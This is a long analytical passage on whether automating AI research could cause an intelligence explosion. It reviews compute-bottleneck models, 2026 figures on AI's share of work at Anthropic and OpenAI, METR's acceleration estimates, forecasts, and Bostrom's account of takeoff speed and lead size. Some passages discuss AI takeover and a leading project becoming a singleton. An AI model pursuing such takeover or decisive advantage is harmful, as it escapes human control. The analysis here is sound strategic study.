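If σ is below 1, there is a hard limit on how much extra labour can speed up software progress. One value that Tom Davidson examines in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* corresponds to a σ of about 0.83. In that case, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. This limit would prevent a runaway explosion but would still allow a year of progress at the current pace every 12 days. Progress would then slow as improvements became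 harder to find.

One commenter on Davidson's post argued that even this limit is too low, because the ratio of labour to computing power in AI research has changed by factors of ten without either becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson found this a convincing objection to the simple model, but less convincing if researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest models.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how much computing power each company used per employee as chips became cheaper relative to staff. If companies respond to cheaper computing power by using much more of it per employee, this suggests that computing power and staff can replace each other.

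They fitted the data in two ways:

- **Total computing power.** If research depends on the total amount, σ is 2.58, so labour and computing power are good substitutes and an explosion is possible.
- **Frontier experiments.** If research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Extra researchers would then achieve almost nothing without more experiments.

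The answers differ because models grew so quickly. A unit of computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, but a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. More efficient algorithms alone don't solve the problem, because they cut costs by the same proportion for experiments and for training the full-size models that the experiments have to imitate, so companies scale up those models too.

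Both estimates are fragile. The dataset has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and some of its wage and chip figures are rough guesses. When Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but these two values fall on opposite sides of the threshold that matters.

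A worse problem with the second estimate is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power. They assumed it was always one-third of the amount used to train models, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which final training runs used only 10 per cent of research and development computing power and experiments used the other 90 per cent. Assuming the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu accept that their result for frontier experiments could be badly wrong if it changed.

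Other evidence also suggests that scale matters. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also tend to take the most computing power to find and test. Hans Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimate that pretraining algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. If better algorithms help only on bigger computers, a company with a fixed stock of chips would soon stop benefiting from them.

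Cunningham and colleagues also give a more optimistic interpretation. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected computing power to keep growing, and they might look for different ones if it stopped. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and Chan and colleagues think more research could improve these predictions. An automated workforce would have a strong incentive to do that research. So I think computing power is the most serious obstacle, but not a proven one.

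### Tasks that AI can't do

The models so far rest on the assumption that AI can do all of the research. If AI can do only 90 per cent of the work, even infinitely fast AI makes the whole process only ten times faster, because the tasks left to people become the bottleneck.

Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven improvement to cause growth spurts. If training a model involves two processes and AI is good at improving only one of them, progress is rapid until that process uses hardly any of the total computing power. Progress then stalls because the other process uses almost all of it. AI is likely to help most where it can check its results easily, such as in making code run faster. But if a piece of code already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, further improvement can at most double its speed.

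More tasks can also be automated as progress accelerates, so the bottleneck may keep shrinking. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek, who found that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks stayed hard to automate. Nobody has good data on which tasks those would be.

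Tadepalli's model sets conditions on how fast automation has to be. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. He argues that the usual model blurs this distinction, and so implies that a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

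In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires capability and efficiency to improve quickly enough at the same time:

- If only efficiency improves, AI gets better and better at the tasks it can already do, while people hold up everything else.
- If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks, but the same number of AI researchers has to cover all of them.

He expresses each condition as a version of r that must exceed 1. For efficiency, he divides growth in AI efficiency by growth in research staff and gets 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, he gets 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency is therefore the more likely bottleneck, and its r was the lower of the two in 80 per cent of his simulations.

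Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an explosion. Uncertainty about efficiency alone accounted for 45 per cent of the variation in whether an explosion occurred, more than all the other inputs combined.

The capability figure is less certain than it looks. Nobody has a complete list of the tasks in AI research, so Tadepalli infers automation from time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Using time horizons from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. METR's time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, the share of work that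 only people can do would fall by more than 90 per cent a year.

Tadepalli gets the 60 per cent from the lengths of 96 tasks that METR uses to test AI. These tasks weren't chosen to represent researchers' work, and real projects may include far more of the long tasks that are slowest to automate. He also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so we can't use his model to judge whether a shortage of computing power would stop an explosion that both of his conditions allow.

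### Training time and data

AI companies also have to wait for their models to train. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. A company can keep improving a model after its main training, but Chan and colleagues don't know by how much.

Daniel Eth and Davidson suggest in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms could make training runs and experiments progressively shorter. But a company that doubles its training efficiency can train either an equally good model in half the time or a better model in the same time. It can't get the full benefit of both. An acceleration that depends on ever shorter training would therefore produce smaller improvements in each round, even if the rounds were much faster.

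Data could run short too. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to provide useful examples for systems that are better than they are. Companies have partly avoided this problem in mathematics and programming, where a model can make many attempts and learn from the ones that work.

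AI research has some of the same advantages, since an AI can change a training program and measure whether the result improves. In biology, similar feedback may take months of laboratory work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop needs only narrow capabilities, so AI could become extraordinarily good at making AI more efficient while its other abilities improved much more slowly. The researchers consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration.

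A project could have a real intelligence explosion by its own measurements and still lack many of the abilities it would need to take over the world and become a singleton.

### Whether the loop is already strong enough

Full automation isn't strictly necessary for acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would become self-sustaining, by which they mean that it would keep speeding up without more people or more computing power. In their model, this happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

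1. how much research effort improves algorithms
2. how much better AI increases research effort
3. how much better algorithms improve AI

They measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For the first quantity, they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which gives a value of 1. For the third, they use 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, which is roughly a 15 per cent increase per point.

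To see whether AI has been doing this, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Even if that figure is accurate, productivity rose by only about 9 per cent per point. Meeting the threshold across the 16 points would have required an almost twelvefold rise.

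Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is too weak to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger. They suspect that the fourfold figure is much too high, and it describes only the work of engineers, which is just one input to research. Both points suggest that the real strength of the loop is below 9 per cent.

But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period. If most of the benefit came during the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that efficiency across the whole development process improves tenfold a year, not threefold. Using the tenfold figure and keeping their other assumptions lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which is below even the 9 per cent average.

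The threshold may instead be higher than 15 per cent. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, each unit of effort is achieving less, which would raise the threshold. Their result is a reasonable best guess, but it is too sensitive to its inputs to rule out a self-sustaining loop today. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish what they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research, because outsiders have to guess most of these figures.

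### Which of Bostrom's speeds the models support

The models best fit a moderate takeoff, which lasts months or years. In the earlier examples where r is greater than 1, progress takes between 1.7 and 4.9 years to become ten times faster. This time counts as part of the takeoff because an AI that can do all of AI research has probably reached Bostrom's human baseline.

A slower takeoff is also consistent with the evidence. If r is below 1, or if experiments need much more computing power, software progress would slow down unless companies kept adding chips. AI could help design and pay for those chips, but chip factories take years to build.

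A fast takeoff is much harder to get from these models. If efficiency starts out tripling each year and r is 1.9, it takes almost two years and a total improvement of about 100,000-fold before efficiency is doubling every day. At an r of 1.5, it takes 2.7 years and a 12-million-fold improvement. At 1.2, it takes more than five years and an improvement of over 100-trillion-fold, which is near the top of the range that Davidson and Houlden think possible. Even if progress eventually became explosive, it would already have been speeding up for years.

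The exception is a very large jump in the speed of progress at the moment of automation. If millions of new AI researchers immediately made progress 100 times faster, the 1.7 years in the table would shrink to about six days. But this would happen only if they needed hardly any extra computing power for experiments and could improve AI without long training runs.

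## How much AI contributes to AI research in 2026

A jump that large would require AI to take over almost all of the research at once, and no company has reported anything like it. Anthropic and OpenAI have reported that AI does a fast-growing share of the work while people direct it. Most of their figures measure how much work AI does, and only a few measure whether better models arrive sooner as a result.

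### Code written and work led

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic previewed Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. The figure covers lines that reach production and can be traced to Claude. It may be slightly low, because the tracing misses some of Claude's code and other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines.

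In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

In September the company published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

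Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. "Leads" is a generous word for AL4, because a person still chooses the task and a junior employee with a clear assignment and a supervisor would meet much the same standard.

Anthropic based the index on internal records, such as Slack messages, and had its own models rate the work. Outsiders can't check those ratings, and the models may overrate Claude's contribution. If they overrated Claude's contribution equally every month, the steep rise would still be real, but the 26 per cent figure would be too high.

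### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

If writing code takes half of a researcher's time, doing it eight times faster makes the whole job only 1.8 times faster. Anthropic has already run into this kind of bottleneck. Its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and they have more new ideas and tools than they can pursue.

Some of the extra code would also never have been written without AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would never have assigned someone to spend four years on them, so they didn't save it four years of research.

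Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, still infers a large gain from the code figures. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to them, and in every one, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumes each line is as good and as concise as the code people wrote before 2025. That assumption is doubtful because many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code until late 2025 and only roughly equal by mid-2026. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

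Staff give much higher numbers when companies ask them directly. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. By October, users of the company's best internal model were reporting about twelve times as much, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered the October answers very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that people had put little effort into their answers, and that one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

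Estimates also depend on whether a survey asks about speed or value. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said that AI tripled the speed of their work but raised its value by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The gap may exist because people use AI most for tasks that matter less.

### Running experiments and choosing them

Claude has improved most at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The 52-fold figure depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so real training runs would speed up far less. The comparison with people is more useful because the model and the person have the same task.

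Anthropic also tried a more open problem, in which a weaker model had to supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that the supervision closed. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

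It is harder to measure how well a model chooses what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a wrong choice, then asked various models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether each suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51 per cent of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64 per cent.

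But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher had done badly. In 127 other cases where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude may therefore be good at catching researchers' mistakes without yet having better judgement than they do. The cases with strong choices are the more important test for an AI that runs its own research programme.

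### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI staff use agents a lot. By mid-August, the median user in the research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

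eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends all day on a failed approach adds a full day to the total.

The success rates are better evidence of what the agents can do. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and success rates generally rose between January and July. Even so, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those tasks are much shorter than the multi-day ones in OpenAI's definition of an intern. The intern claim may still be fair, because interns need help too, but it doesn't mean the agents can work alone.

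OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by stage of research. Output grew in every category between January and August, notably in technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output. Researchers each ran more experiments, but OpenAI's computing power also grew, so the company can't attribute the increase to agents alone.

### What outside tests show

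METR's time horizons were the best-known independent measure of how much work AI can do alone. According to Anthropic, they grew from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later, and their doubling time fell from seven months to about four. METR then estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks can measure.

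METR's time-horizon measure is now too uncertain to show whether progress is still accelerating. METR described the figures it published in June 2026 as not robust. When a model can do nearly all of the tasks in a test, the test can't show whether the model is slightly better than the test requires or vastly better.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on work closer to real research. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. The outcome was similar when one case was repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

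Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may judge a machine's answer to their own question too harshly. The result still fits the companies' data, in which agents are much better at carrying out research than at deciding which research is worth doing.

### Whether progress itself has sped up

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is the point where AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. A month later, Anthropic again found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety report that accompanies a new model). According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential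 RSI in 2027*, the card gave an estimate of at least a 1.5-times speedup.

METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November. Its main evidence was a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic calculates for its own models, including three unreleased ones. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the figure at 1.7, and most of the difference comes from newer models that METR could include.

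Taking other evidence into account, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the increase. On those figures, AI has raised the pace to roughly 1.8 times its old level, just short of Anthropic's threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the same report alongside Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

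Readers have good reason not to rely too heavily on the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so they largely have to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, arguing that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster too.

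METR also warned that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either problem would make the acceleration look larger than it is. But the estimate could be too low for the near future if AI takes over more of the research.

Progress can speed up for reasons other than automation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new technique like this could also have started Anthropic's speedup. According to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR concluded that a breakthrough, new data or extra hiring might have begun the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted so long.

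METR was confident that Anthropic's training runs had not been growing faster than before. But they had still been growing, so the report doesn't show what would happen with a fixed stock of chips. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress within twelve months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and had little confidence in the conclusion.

### Naam's estimate that the loop is too weak

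The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks none of this amounts to an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which the threshold was an almost twelvefold rise in research effort over 16 points on the Epoch index.

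With the other inputs that Cunningham and colleagues use, the loop would be 5 to 10 times too weak if AI had multiplied research effort by only about 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 points. So Naam's conclusion depends mostly on how much AI helps researchers, and also on how fast software efficiency has been growing. The table applies three of the estimates above to the same model.

| How much AI raised research effort | If efficiency triples each year | If efficiency grows tenfold each year |
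|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (change in value of work, March 2025 to March 2026, in METR's survey) | 5.7 times too weak | 2.7 times too weak |
| 2 times (Kwa's minimum) | 3.6 times too weak | 1.7 times too weak |
| 4 times (Anthropic's March poll) | 1.8 times too weak | Strong enough |

Naam's range is reasonable if the lowest estimate of AI's help is right and efficiency grows slowly. It looks too pessimistic for most other combinations, though only the most generous one produces a self-sustaining loop. None of the three estimates directly measures research effort, and the poll in the last row is probably the least reliable.

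Naam's figure describes the loop's present strength, but the loop could also get stronger. An AI that can do a few more kinds of research task might raise researchers' output by much more than the last improvement did. Naam accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration yet. METR's report is the best reply, because it drew on unreleased models that he couldn't have seen. Mowshowitz thinks that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen a sudden step at Mythos but no change in the underlying rate. But METR's finding doesn't refute the calculation about the loop. AI can double the pace of progress while the number of people and chips keeps growing, and still be too weak to keep progress accelerating without that growth.

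The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas support Naam on diminishing returns. They find that progress has sped up but that each unit of it takes more research spending than the last, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* Naam makes a similar point about adding agents in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* In the experiments he reviews, more agents often solve a problem sooner but help much less with harder problems. If that holds for AI research, the millions of AI researchers that a company could run after full automation would be worth far less than millions of good human ones.

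The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees, arguing that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition in 2023 to a reported solution of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize. He thinks both fields contain many easy gains for anyone persistent enough to look for them. His example is a good reason not to assume that a weakness in AI models will last. It is less useful for predicting how fast AI research will progress, because mathematicians can check a proof without the large experiments that AI research often requires.

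### What researchers and forecasters expected

The researchers who build these systems were already taking the possibility seriously before most of the 2026 figures existed. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The others worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

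Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps programmers and gradually becomes an independent researcher. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at companies.

According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 also expected companies to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. In the main text, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, and a fifth expected public release.

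These counts don't represent the whole field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven took part. They found some participants by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion", and others through personal contacts and recommendations. People who think the subject is silly were less likely to be asked and probably less likely to accept. The reasons participants gave are therefore more useful than the percentages.

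In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, AI makes a leading company's algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster by early 2026, three times as fast by January 2027, four times as fast by March and 50 times as fast by September. Superintelligence arrives around the end of that year. This is a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale.

The scenario's authors graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, while most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. Stretching the whole timetable to match that pace would move its end from late 2027 to around mid-2029.

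Mowshowitz thinks METR's finding means the world is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Both assessments could be right, because the grading covers 2025 and most of METR's new evidence comes from 2026. The comparison is loose because the scenario's multipliers refer only to algorithms, while scores on Anthropic's index also rise with computing power.

METR's report has changed some forecasts. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published new timelines in response, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz is somewhat more cautious in *Quickly, There's No Time*, where he puts the probability that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at not far below 50 per cent.

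### Signs that the crossover is near

METR's estimates allow a rough guess at how close Anthropic is to the crossover, where AI drives most of its own improvement. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI supplies 80 per cent of the increase, AI accounts for 0.8 of every 2 units of progress, or 40 per cent. If the pace has tripled, which is the top of METR's range, and AI's share of the increase is the same, AI accounts for 1.6 of every 3 units, or 53 per cent.

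This calculation makes the crossover look closer than it probably is. It estimates how much slower Anthropic would be without AI, but not how much would get done without people, who still choose the goals and correct the agents. When two contributors depend on each other, taking away either can stop most of the work, so their shares needn't add up to 100 per cent.

Better evidence would come from what AI achieves when people do less:

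- **Independent work.** Anthropic would report a substantial share of its research at AL5, where Claude finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without a person. In August the share was zero.
- **Fewer corrections on long tasks.** Agents would regularly finish projects lasting days or weeks with nobody stepping in, and independent researchers would accept the results.
- **Better choices of direction.** Models would beat researchers' strong decisions more than half the time, and companies would act on those choices when allocating chips.
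- **Repeated acceleration.** Progress would go on speeding up while staff and computing power grew no faster than before. If Anthropic's pace stayed at twice the old rate, AI would have given it a large one-off gain. A rise to three times and then five would be much stronger evidence of a loop.

The share of code written by Claude would be a poor measure of how much AI contributes to AI research, because it could rise from 80 to 100 per cent while people still decided what all of the code was for.

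## Whether the leading project would pull away from its rivals

Several companies could reach the crossover within weeks of one another. AI progress might then become explosive without giving any of them the power to overrule the others. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom bases his argument for a single winner on comparing the length of the takeoff with the lag, which is how long after the first project the second reaches the same capability.

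### Comparing the lag with the takeoff

If the second project lags the first by longer than the takeoff lasts, the first finishes its takeoff before the second begins. Suppose the takeoff lasts three days and the lag is four months. By the time the second project reaches human-level AI, the first has had strong superintelligence for almost four months. If the takeoff lasts 30 years, a four-month lag makes little difference, because both projects are improving at the same time for nearly all of those years.

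Bostrom thinks two projects are highly unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time, and that several are highly likely to go through a slow one together. He thinks a moderate takeoff could go either way.

Two takeoffs can overlap and still leave one project far ahead. In Bostrom's example, two projects each need nine months to get from the human baseline to the crossover, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If the second project starts six months after the first, it is still three months short of the crossover when the first one finishes. Bostrom compares the projects to cyclists climbing a hill, where the gap widens once the leader gets over the top and speeds up on the way down.

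The example depends on his assumption that most of the growth comes at the end. If progress were steady throughout the year, the follower would have made half the leader's progress by the time the leader finished.

### What a four-month lag is worth

Suppose two projects follow the same growth curve, four months apart. The leader's advantage then equals its own growth over the last four months. If software efficiency triples every year, the leader's software is about 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's (3^(4/12)). If efficiency grows tenfold every month, it is 10,000 times as efficient (10^4).

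| Growth in efficiency | Advantage with a seven-week lag | Advantage with a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Tenfold a year | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| Twofold a month | 3 times | 16 times |
| Tenfold a month | 41 times | 10,000 times |

A rival could make up for a 1.4-fold disadvantage by using 1.4 times as many chips, but nobody could buy enough chips to make up for a 10,000-fold disadvantage.

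The leader's advantage would probably grow late and quickly. In the economists' model of research with an r of 1.5, the leader and a rival four months behind would look like close competitors for most of the takeoff. Efficiency starts out tripling each year, which makes the leader about 1.4 times as efficient as the rival. After two and a half years, progress is ten times faster than at the start, and the leader is 11 times as efficient. Three months after that, progress is 100 times faster than at the start, and the leader is more than 2,000 times as efficient.

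These figures assume that growth lasts long enough for the leader to improve 10,000-fold in four months. If software reached its limits sooner, the leader would stop improving and the follower would catch up within four months, unless the leader had used that time to prevent this. The figures also cover only efficiency, so the leader wouldn't necessarily have 10,000 times as much money or military strength.

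### Lags in past technology races

To estimate how long the lag might be, Bostrom looked at six Cold War technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important.

| Technology | First | Second | Bostrom's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 36 months |
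| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 1 month |
| Deployed intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

The dates are accurate, but three of the lags depend on what counts as the same achievement. Bostrom's table gives 1953 for the Soviet fusion bomb, which would make the lag nine months. His figure of 36 months fits only the 1955 test, which he describes in a note as the first "true" Soviet fusion bomb because most of its power came from fusion.

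The one-month lag in human spaceflight is the time between Yuri Gagarin's orbit and Alan Shepard's 15-minute flight, which didn't reach orbit. John Glenn became the first American in orbit ten months after Gagarin. The winner in intercontinental missiles is open to dispute. The Soviet Union flew one successfully in August 1957, about 15 months before the United States flew one over its full range, but the United States deployed them first. Bostrom acknowledges that such gaps are often somewhat arbitrary.

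Whichever dates we choose, the lags run from about a month to five years. As Bostrom points out, all of them are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. But copying software may not require factories, as building bombs and rockets does. Bostrom also mentions public-key cryptography, which uses mathematics to let strangers communicate securely. Cryptographers working for the British government discovered its main ideas in the early 1970s and kept them secret. Academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1978. A purely intellectual lead can therefore last for years if nobody outside knows about it, although this one did not make Britain dominant.

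The lag also depends on how many projects are competing. Bostrom suggests treating each project's finishing time as a random draw from a bell curve. If the standard deviation is a year, the expected gap between first and second place is 13.5 months with two projects, 6.4 months with ten and 4.3 months with a hundred. The gap narrows slowly as competitors are added, and Bostrom expects only a handful of serious ones. But he treats the projects as independent, when real projects learn from each other.

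### Why the crossover matters for the lead

Before the crossover, a project depends heavily on research from the rest of the world. It uses published algorithms, other companies' chips and engineers who trained elsewhere. Katja Grace argues in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, that if most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, then the rest of the world, including the project's rivals, is probably improving about as fast as the project.

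Suppose a project gets 90 per cent of its progress from outside and 10 per cent from its own work. Doubling the speed of its own research would make its overall progress only 10 per cent faster. After the crossover, the proportions might be reversed, and the same doubling would make its overall progress 90 per cent faster. Its rivals would get none of the benefit unless something leaked.

The crossover gives a project a chance to break away, but doesn't guarantee it. Its rivals may be about to cross over too, and the leader's new ideas may still reach them by the same routes as before.

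### How rivals catch up

Publication is the most direct way for a leading project's advances to reach its rivals. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Publishing source code gives rivals something to copy and so helps them much more than publishing goals. Announcing a capability can also help competitors by showing them that it is possible. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it worked. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with comparable reported results and published its method.

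Employees carry knowledge with them when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. Developers also share many suppliers. Most buy chips from Nvidia or have their own designs made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so improvements in chip production tend to reach several companies at about the same time.

Spies can shorten a rival's lag without eliminating it. The Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and still took 49 months to catch up. Even with good information, it had to produce its own plutonium. A trained AI model is easier to steal than plutonium, since a thief can send it over a network or carry it out on a storage device.

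Bostrom thinks a rival might need many months to switch to a better approach even if it could watch the leader closely. When a participant in Grace's discussion asked why a rival with access to the leader's code couldn't just run it, another replied that the code might suit only the leader's hardware, and that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing. These are reasons to expect some delay, but a thief with the finished model and enough chips could skip most of the research.

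A rival can also learn from a model without stealing it. In a technique called distillation, a developer asks another company's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This works only if the rival can use the model, so a leader could prevent it by keeping its best system to itself.

### How a leader gets further ahead

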